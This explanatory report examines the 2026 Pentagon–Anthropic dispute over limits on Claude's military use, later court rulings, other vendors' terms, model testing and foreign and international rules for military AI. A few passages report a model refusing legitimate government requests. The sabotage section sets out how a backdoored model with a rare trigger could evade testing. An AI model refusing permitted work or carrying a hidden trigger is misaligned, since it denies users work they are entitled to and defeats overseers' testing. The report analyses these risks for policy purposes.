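Anthropic had different reasons for keeping its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A later model could remove this objection by passing good enough tests. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine phone-location records that an agency had lawfully bought with social media posts, and work out which protests millions of people had attended. No test result could answer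 this objection, because a more accurate model would do this better. Anthropic also worried about reliability in surveillance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The limit on weapons leaves out much of the risk, because it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. The limit didn't stop US Central Command from using Claude inside Maven in the war with Iran, presumably because people approved the strikes.

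### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". According to an account the government did not dispute, he also called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

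Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in use.

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters that declared it a supply chain risk under two different laws. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who led the negotiations, had told Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

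The government later narrowed the ban on contractors' use of Claude. It told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for work with other federal agencies, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). It also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's broader order.

### The Pentagon's argument

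Americans elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress can outlaw a use of AI that it thinks is wrong, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, commanders would have to follow dozens of companies' rules as well as the law, and voters could not change any of those companies' rules. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a statement quoted by Fox News that operational control belongs to the military, not a technology company.

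Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during a fight. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. People on a base under missile attack would have no time to call, and the company could refuse, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

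Even a narrow prohibition can be hard to apply. If Claude directed the guns defending a base against uncrewed drones, Anthropic and the Pentagon could reasonably disagree about whether that was lethal autonomous warfare, and an officer would need an answer before the drones arrived. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling technology the military depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

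The Pentagon's last argument was that Anthropic could sabotage military operations. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

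Such sabotage is technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, showed that a model can be trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour. If the trigger appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests, testers who tried 1,000 requests would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a careful saboteur would choose a much rarer trigger. But any vendor could do this, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. It argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

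The argument that AI models are black boxes also creates a problem for the Pentagon. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model is too opaque for testers to rule out sabotage, they will also struggle to show that it is reliable enough to choose targets, whichever company made it.

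### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, so it may know of weaknesses that a short military test would miss. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing its conduct of operations. A crane maker can likewise refuse to sell a ten-tonne crane for lifting twenty tonnes without taking over the building site. The law also doesn't guarantee that a model works. Officials could lawfully approve a drone whose model often confuses buses with launchers, and the mistakes would harm civilians or US troops.

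Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever had or wanted a veto over operations. It says the usage policy is only a contract, and that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce the limits. It adds that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and that Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The brief also argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and secretly subverted its systems instead of arguing in public.

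The claim that Anthropic can't interfere is convincing for remote control, but less so for refusals. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a deployed model can decline one in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Testers could measure this risk by giving a new version 1,000 legitimate military tasks and counting the refusals, then reject the version if there were too many.

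The Pentagon has a good case against letting the developer decide whether a model is reliable enough for weapons, because the reliability needed depends on the alternative. A commander might accept a 5 per cent error rate to stop missiles about to hit a city, but not to attack trucks on a busy road, and Anthropic is in no position to make that choice. But to choose well, the commander needs to know whether the error rate is 5 per cent or 30. Michael's memo argued about control and trust instead of providing test results that would show this.

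I think Anthropic is better placed to explain how Claude fails, and the Pentagon to judge how much failure is acceptable in a mission. Whether a company may refuse to allow a lawful use of its product is a separate question. Normally it may, because a seller can decline a contract and the buyer can go elsewhere. The lawsuits were about what the government may do to a company that declines, beyond buying from someone else.

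### What the courts decided

Each of the two designations went to a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on purchasing across the government |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
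| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticising the government. She also found that the Pentagon had given the company no chance to respond first. The law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Meanwhile, the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic and discussed working with it on its newer model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos in April.

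Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit took a different approach from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the court's September decision to uphold the designation. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract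 term, not because the company favoured AI regulation, and that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the Pentagon's decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

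The courts may have differed partly because the laws are worded differently. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is broader than the other law's "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about how to interpret the events, which Lin saw as retaliation and Katsas and Rao saw as a failed negotiation.

Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other model, is safe enough for autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks". A future defense secretary could lawfully use that authority to buy a model that fails often or to reject one that works.

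On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, but whether it has is unconfirmed. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

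### What other companies accepted

OpenAI and Google also said they had limits, although Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The two companies wrote their limits in ways the Pentagon could accept. The table gives the terms as the companies or the press first described them, between February and April 2026.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control after delivery |
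|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which refused the new terms | Forbidden | Mass surveillance forbidden | None over models the Pentagon has deployed |
| OpenAI | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden | Runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software |
| Google | Not meant for use without appropriate human oversight | Not meant for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations |
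| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | No special limits announced |

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and published some of the wording. The company added the clause on domestic surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. The clause on weapons adds little, because it applies only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and Hegseth can rewrite it.

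OpenAI's technical arrangements may matter more than that clause. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model that runs only in a data centre, so cloud deployment rules out some autonomous weapons whatever the contract allows. OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its safety software and that security-cleared staff would stay involved. This seems to give OpenAI more practical ability to interrupt a military user than Anthropic has, although the Pentagon treated Anthropic as the threat. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He runs a rival company, so his opinion is weak evidence, but outsiders can't check how well the safeguards work on classified systems.

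The technology news site The Information reported Google's terms in April. Their phrase "appropriate human oversight" is as hard to test as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems, according to press reports.

Defence firms have less reason to object. Anduril makes autonomous weapons, so a ban on them would end much of its business. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, has publicly argued that elected leaders should set the rules. Palantir sells a platform that runs other companies' models, and the military got access to Claude through partners like Palantir. When a model's maker forbids a use, the platform company has to pass that limit on to the Pentagon or find another model. Under Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, platform companies now have to choose models whose terms allow any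 lawful use.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements that cleared eight firms for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI) and the start-up Reflection AI. Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing services, and Nvidia mainly makes chips but also releases models, so commanders have fewer than eight alternatives to Claude. Nvidia and Reflection build models that customers can download as weights, the numerical settings that training produces. The Pentagon could run such a model on its own computers and examine it without the maker's help. That would address the worry about a vendor switching it off, but would not rule out a fault hidden during training.

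### Who tests the models first?

Before the military uses a commercial model, up to three groups may have tested it, and none of them sees everything.

| Tester | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, weights and earlier versions | What troops ask the model and what they do with its answers |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Some models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Everyday military use |
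| Military testers and cloud providers | Realistic tasks, including secret ones, and the people who will use the model | Training data and, for most commercial models, the weights |

Developers can test a model most deeply because they can examine its internal workings and compare it with earlier versions, but they also profit when it passes. In 2025 an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does rigorous safety testing but does not share its weights (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first central AI office, said that sharing weights would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more than question the model from outside.

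CAISI, which is part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before their public release, and in May 2026 it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards so it can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI mainly tests for dangers to national security, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A model that poses none of these dangers could still be bad at telling a launcher from a bus. The agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release or a military purchase.

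Military testers are the ones who can find out whether a model suits a military task. According to the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested the security of each new version of Claude and ran their own evaluations before approving it for operations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the evaluations. A deployed version does not change, so the results stay valid until the Pentagon replaces it.

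This account comes from Anthropic's sworn statements. The company had a reason to make the testing sound thorough, since good testing makes hidden sabotage less likely. The account is more credible because the government did not dispute it and used it in its own arguments, but the pass marks and results are not public. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had vetted the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI before awarding contracts, an official mentioned "risk management practices" and declined to say more. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the outlet that proper testing usually takes much longer than those awards did. However, the Pentagon still had time after the awards to test the models before anyone relied on them.

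Once a model is in use, its developer learns little about how it performs. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. If Claude started inventing coordinates in a secret planning system, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon told the company.

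## What do other governments require?

British rules for military AI are among the most detailed published outside the United States, and they cover both weapons and software that only advises people. NATO, India, Australia and France have published principles or methods that leave much of the testing to officials' discretion. China, Russia and Israel publish so little that outsiders can't tell how they test a particular system. Ukraine tests many systems in battle, which gives developers results quickly but often leaves failures unexplained.

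| | Who tests | What sets the level of approval | Does it bind? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Project teams and suppliers, with a separate team to verify models | The risk left after safeguards, on five levels | Yes, inside the ministry, with room for exceptions | The main directive, a progress report, some ethics panel minutes |
| NATO | Mostly member states | Left to members | The principles are a political commitment | The principles |
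| India | Unclear | Unclear | Appears to be guidance | The principles |
| Australia | The defence department and contractors | Risk, under a 2021 method | The method doesn't | The method |
| France | The arms procurement agency and the forces | Unclear, apart from a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons | The ban is government policy | The defence ethics committee's opinion |
| China | Military test units | Not public | General testing rules do | Position papers, procurement notices |
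| Russia | The military and developers | Not public | Unclear for AI | Position papers, a few reports of failures |
| Israel | Unclear | Not public | Unclear | General statements |
| Ukraine | Developers, the defence ministry and front-line units | Ministry approval for regular supply | Yes, for regular supply | Some success rates, few failures |

### The British directive

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook for AI. Its first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), binds everyone in the ministry, from researchers to the troops who use a system. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. The second part, which contains guidance, is not public.

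JSP 936 covers several things that the American rules for weapons leave out, including programmes that recommend courses of action to a commander and image-recognition software on an analyst's computer. It also covers language models, which the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI omits. It excludes office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where their output carries little risk.

The directive is policy, so ministers can change it without asking Parliament. Its cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the tools needed to meet them are still in development. A team that can't comply must assess the extra risk and manage it. The ministry couldn't realistically have paused every AI project until those tools were ready, but outsiders can't tell how many systems in use don't meet the requirements.

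Project teams rate each use of AI by how likely it is to fail and how bad a failure would be. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | Apparently the same |
| Major | A committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
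| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

AI used in attacks gets special attention whatever its rating, as do novel and contentious uses. The ministry's AI policy unit must be told about any of these uses if the ethical risk is high enough to require a decision at the most senior level.

The weak point is that teams rate the remaining risk on the assumption that their safeguards are "working as intended". As under MIL-STD-882E, the rating can therefore depend on an officer catching the software's mistakes, even if nobody has tested whether officers do. For example, a project team could add an officer to check the launcher classifier's labels and lower the risk rating from severe to moderate. The Army could then approve the classifier without the senior official seeing the case.

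### What evidence British teams need

JSP 936 requires teams to set performance targets for the conditions in which they intend to use a system. They must then show that the system meets those targets, and the more harm a failure would do, the more confident they must be. JSP 936 does not set any pass marks itself.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate data for training, testing and verification | Verification data collected separately, including rare cases |
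| Performance | Tests across the intended conditions, and proof that the system behaves safely outside them | Measures of how much of those conditions the tests covered |
| Human review | Users take part in testing | Other sources of information for the person being advised, and expert checks on important outputs |
| Updates | Tests of both old and new behaviour | Contracts that give the ministry access to data and algorithms |

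The recommended steps on human review are the most likely to reduce automation bias, because they give the officer information besides the classifier's label. But teams may leave these steps out if they think they are impractical.

JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document where all of a system's training and test data came from, including data from third parties. This may be too strict for language models, because the makers of commercial models rarely disclose where their data came from. A team that wants to use one will probably have to treat the missing information as an extra risk. JSP 936 also forbids teams to adopt AI where the problems of assuring it create too much risk, but it lets them decide what level of risk is too high.

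Where AI replaces people or older software, a team can argue that it is at least as good overall. That is a sensible standard, but an overall figure can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose analysts misidentify 40 of 500 vehicles in summer images and 40 of 500 in winter ones, while the classifier that replaces them misidentifies 10 in summer and 65 in winter. The classifier makes fewer mistakes in total, 75 against 80, but an army fighting in winter would be much better off with the analysts. Testers would catch this if the team had set a separate target for winter.

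### Does Britain follow its own rules?

Each of 17 defence organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who reports every year on whether the organisation follows the policy. These officers check that their organisation has suitable procedures, but they don't test or certify anything, and the project team remains responsible for the evidence. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects, but it doesn't create an equivalent of the Pentagon's operational test office.

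The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first set of yearly reports. It describes the work as at a "formative stage", and every organisation reported needing more qualified staff. It also concludes that each organisation's governance matches the amount of AI it uses, but the evidence for this is weak because the organisations assessed themselves and the ministry published no test results. *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

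The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The November 2024 text is still the latest publicly known version. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that software and AI have had a three-month purchasing route since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Most of that time was not spent on testing, so a faster award need not mean weaker tests, but three months leaves little time to repeat a test that goes badly. CSIS also found that the directive's requirement for monitoring after purchase had not yet become concrete contract terms.

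In June 2026 the UK government also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports to the head of the armed forces. According to its announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" but will work within strict assurance processes. The announcement doesn't list the exemptions. The taskforce has a similar purpose to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, though the British government has not described testing as a barrier. In the Ministry of Defence's letter to staff that month, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and other leaders promised a legal and ethical framework for AI. They also plan to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". That would be very hard for open-ended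 tasks such as planning a defence.

The ministry already has a more modest tool, the AI Model Arena, which it developed with the British company Advai. Suppliers can use it to test their models on military tasks, including under attack by an adversary. According to CSIS, the arena is still a pilot without permanent funding, and the ministry has not decided how to use its results in later monitoring. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook with templates for recording what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still unfinished, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

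Critics think the safeguards are falling behind. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, make a similar case and note that the new government has "doubled down" on military AI. Britain publishes more about its procedures than most countries. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show outside experts questioning the Army about its early use of JSP 936. But Britain is about as secretive as the United States about the error rates of systems in use.

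### NATO

NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability includes testing throughout a system's life under the certification procedures of NATO or its members. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't set a minimum number of tests or specify who can approve a system that fails one.

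A review board was supposed to turn the principles into something testers could use. It began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). In November 2024, JSP 936 still described the standard as in development, and it is unconfirmed whether NATO has issued it since. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once it exists, but member states can choose whether to use the board's tools, according to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board*. Since members own most of the alliance's weapons, national rules would still govern how the radar-hunting drone is tested.

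A common standard could still save work. Before British troops use a Dutch classifier, a British officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. A NATO certificate could supply much of the evidence if the Dutch had tested the classifier in conditions like those the British troops would face.

### The EU's exemption

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force in Europe, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the Act's preamble says international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The Act therefore sets no requirements for a French or German classifier built only to find missile launchers.

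Dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, are more complicated.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells image-recognition software to both an army and the border police | Yes, to the product it sells for both purposes |
| An army takes a civilian system and uses it to find targets | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends a military drone's software to a flood-rescue service | Yes, to the rescue work |

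The Act's requirements then depend on how the system is used. Software that identifies people at a border may count as high-risk, which brings requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Few requirements or none may apply to a rescue tool. Makers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them for serious risks. An army that buys such a model benefits from that work, but the evaluations won't show whether the model can calculate a convoy's travel time.

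### India, Australia and France

India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. A Defence AI Council gives strategic guidance and a separate agency helps the forces adopt AI, according to Gowri (2025). It is less clear what the framework requires when a system performs badly. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, whose chairman helped launch the framework, develops many of India's weapons, so it would be a poor choice as the only judge of its own systems.

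In 2021 Australia's defence science agency published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. It has a checklist, a table of risks, and a more detailed legal and ethical plan for risky projects. The method is neither binding nor official policy. Australia's general policy on AI in government binds most departments but excludes defence. The title of The Cove's comparison of allied standards suggests that Australia has not yet chosen its own standard of human control.

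Britain's JSP 936 contains no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks almost any concept could meet its principles if engineers design it well. France, by contrast, has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2021 opinion, its defence ethics committee distinguished these from "partially autonomous" weapons, which stay within limits set by a commander and which it considered acceptable under certain conditions. The radar-hunting drone would probably fall into the second group, since a commander chooses its search area and its list of radars. The ban therefore rules out few weapons that anyone is close to buying, and French testers, like American ones, still have to show that the drone stays within its limits.

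### China, Russia and Israel

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons that nobody can recall. China has not published rules showing how its armed forces apply this position.

China has binding rules for testing military equipment in general. New regulations took effect in February 2022, according to state media, and Chinese practice divides testing into performance tests, operational tests and an assessment in service. Those stages resemble the American ones, but the public accounts contain no pass marks for AI and no information on who can waive a test.

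Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI from 2020, and later 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. These records show what the forces buy and from whom, but a notice that a unit has bought target-recognition software is no evidence that the software works. Military journals are more revealing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the centre's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that they worried about poor data and about how to test AI systems. Their concerns make it less likely that China has secretly solved the problems that trouble American testers, but don't show whether commanders wait for the tests before using the systems.

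Russia told the United Nations that in 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI. It describes reliability, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to intervene as possible forms of human control. The public record doesn't show who approves a system or what evidence they need.

Accounts of Russian trials are rare, but one describes the Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle that Russia tried out in Syria. In 2018 a Russian military researcher told a conference that it had lost contact with its operators 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Russia announced the vehicle's adoption the following year. Engineers may have fixed the radio link by then, but no published test shows that they did. The Uran-9 was not an AI weapon in the modern sense, so the case is better evidence of Russia's willingness to field equipment after a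 bad trial than of how it tests AI.

Israel's military is among the most experienced in using AI, but its rules are nearly as hard to find. The army says that its lawyers review new weapons. In 2025 the defence ministry opened a directorate for AI and autonomy, but its main job is to develop such systems. The best-known account of an Israeli test still comes from anonymous officers, whose description of how the army checked Lavender is disputed.

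### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry approves equipment for regular supply, but developers learn much of what they know from units in combat. Brave1, a government platform for defence technology, began offering foreign companies combat testing in July 2025. According to Reuters, a company sends its product, trains Ukrainian troops online and waits for their report. If Russian jamming defeats a drone, its developer might send new software within a week, which is faster than American weapons programmes can manage.

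Front-line use also involves an enemy who is trying to win and crews who are tired and frightened, conditions that test ranges reproduce poorly. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The improvement is plausible, because a drone that steers itself through the last part of its flight can keep going despite jamming that would cut off its pilot.

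The size of the improvement is harder to establish because crews choose which drone to use on which target. Suppose both kinds of drone hit 80 per cent of parked vehicles and 20 per cent of moving ones.

| | Attacks on parked vehicles | Attacks on moving vehicles | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones | 10 | 90 | 26 of 100 |
| Self-steering drones | 90 | 10 | 74 of 100 |

In this invented example, the self-steering drones appear almost three times as good but are actually no better. Testers could remove this bias by choosing at random which drone a crew launches. Few commanders would accept a random choice for an important target, but they might for routine ones.

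Missing records are a bigger problem. Ukraine gives units points for hits they can prove on video, and units can exchange those points for more equipment. The scheme produces a lot of footage of successes but gives crews little reason to document a drone that flew into a field. A drone that attacked the wrong vehicle after losing its video link may leave no record. Without records of such failures, developers can't calculate the drone's precision, which is what a commander most needs to know before using it near civilians.

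Results from the front also go out of date quickly and may not apply elsewhere. A classifier that works on Russian vehicles in farmland could do badly among fishing boats in the Taiwan Strait. This hardly matters to Ukraine, which needs weapons that work this month against one enemy. A foreign buyer would have to repeat many of the tests, but it would have time to do so because its own troops would not be under attack.

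## What does international law require, and what are states negotiating?

International law requires most states to check, before they adopt a weapon, whether using it would be illegal. It doesn't specify how many tests a state must run, what error rate is acceptable or who else may see the results. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

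### The duty to review new weapons

The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, China and Russia, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The United States has nevertheless reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons.

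A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state concerned, so an army that buys a drone its ally has flown for years still has to review it.

Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state, and no international body checks the conclusions. In a typical review, lawyers first establish what the weapon does and how commanders expect to use it. They check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as with blinding lasers. Then they ask whether it inevitably causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a military target. A weapon that passes may still be illegal to use in some places, so the lawyers can attach conditions, such as keeping it out of towns.

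Lawyers reviewing a rifle need to know how accurate it is and what its bullets do to a body, while the soldier chooses the target. The radar-hunting drone does part of the choosing, so its reviewers also depend on tests of how it chooses. If those tests were poor, the lawyers may approve a weapon that behaves quite differently in the field than it did in testing.

### What an error rate means in law

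Three rules matter most for the launcher classifier. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians.

In the earlier example, the classifier raised 68 alarms among 1,000 objects, and 49 were false. A drone that attacked on every alarm would hit a civilian object in 72 per cent of its attacks, and nobody could credibly claim to have directed it at military targets. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were military, 17 per cent of its attacks would hit civilian objects. Lawyers might therefore forbid this use on a busy road but consider it in a remote launch area, though a 17 per cent rate could be illegal there too.

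An attack on the wrong target isn't automatically a violation. If a commander reasonably believes that a bus is a launcher, the law may treat the attack as an honest mistake. But a commander who has read the system's test report knows how often its alarms are false, and can't reasonably treat an alarm alone as proof. This gives armed forces a perverse incentive to test less, because a mistake looks more honest if the commander didn't know the false alarm rate. The rule on precautions partly counters this incentive, since a force that skipped feasible tests would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

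Sari (2026), a legal paper from the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the actual person or object. The classifier's label is one piece of information, and its error rate helps to assess how reliable that label is. Neither is enough to verify the target, because the duty applies to the particular vehicle the drone is about to hit, and the error rate is an average across many. If an analyst with separate intelligence could reject 45 of the 49 false alarms while keeping 18 of the 19 real targets, the share of correct targets would rise from 28 to 82 per cent. An attacker who has time for that check but skips it has not taken every feasible precaution.

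Proportionality matters even when the classifier identifies the target correctly. If the drone's software counts four civilians near a launcher but usually misses half the people present, the commander should expect about eight. A commander who doesn't know about this error will weigh the attack against only half the likely civilian harm.

A fixed maximum error rate would be easier to test against, but it would ignore the circumstances of each attack. A rate that is unacceptable when an analyst has ten minutes to check the target may be lawful when the target is a launcher that will fire in one minute. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't state how much doubt is enough. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that only "substantial doubt" counts.

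A state can call almost any test result good enough. Its own reviewers can restrict this discretion by writing a limit into each approval, such as at most one false alarm in 20 in a named region. A classifier would then lose its approval if a later test exceeded that limit.

### Reviews of changing, advisory and secret systems

Engineers may retrain a weapon's classifier a month after lawyers review the weapon. States in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) tried to settle when such a change requires a new review. An earlier draft of the group's text, the *Rolling text* (2025), recommended reviewing any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on the weapon's expected effects.

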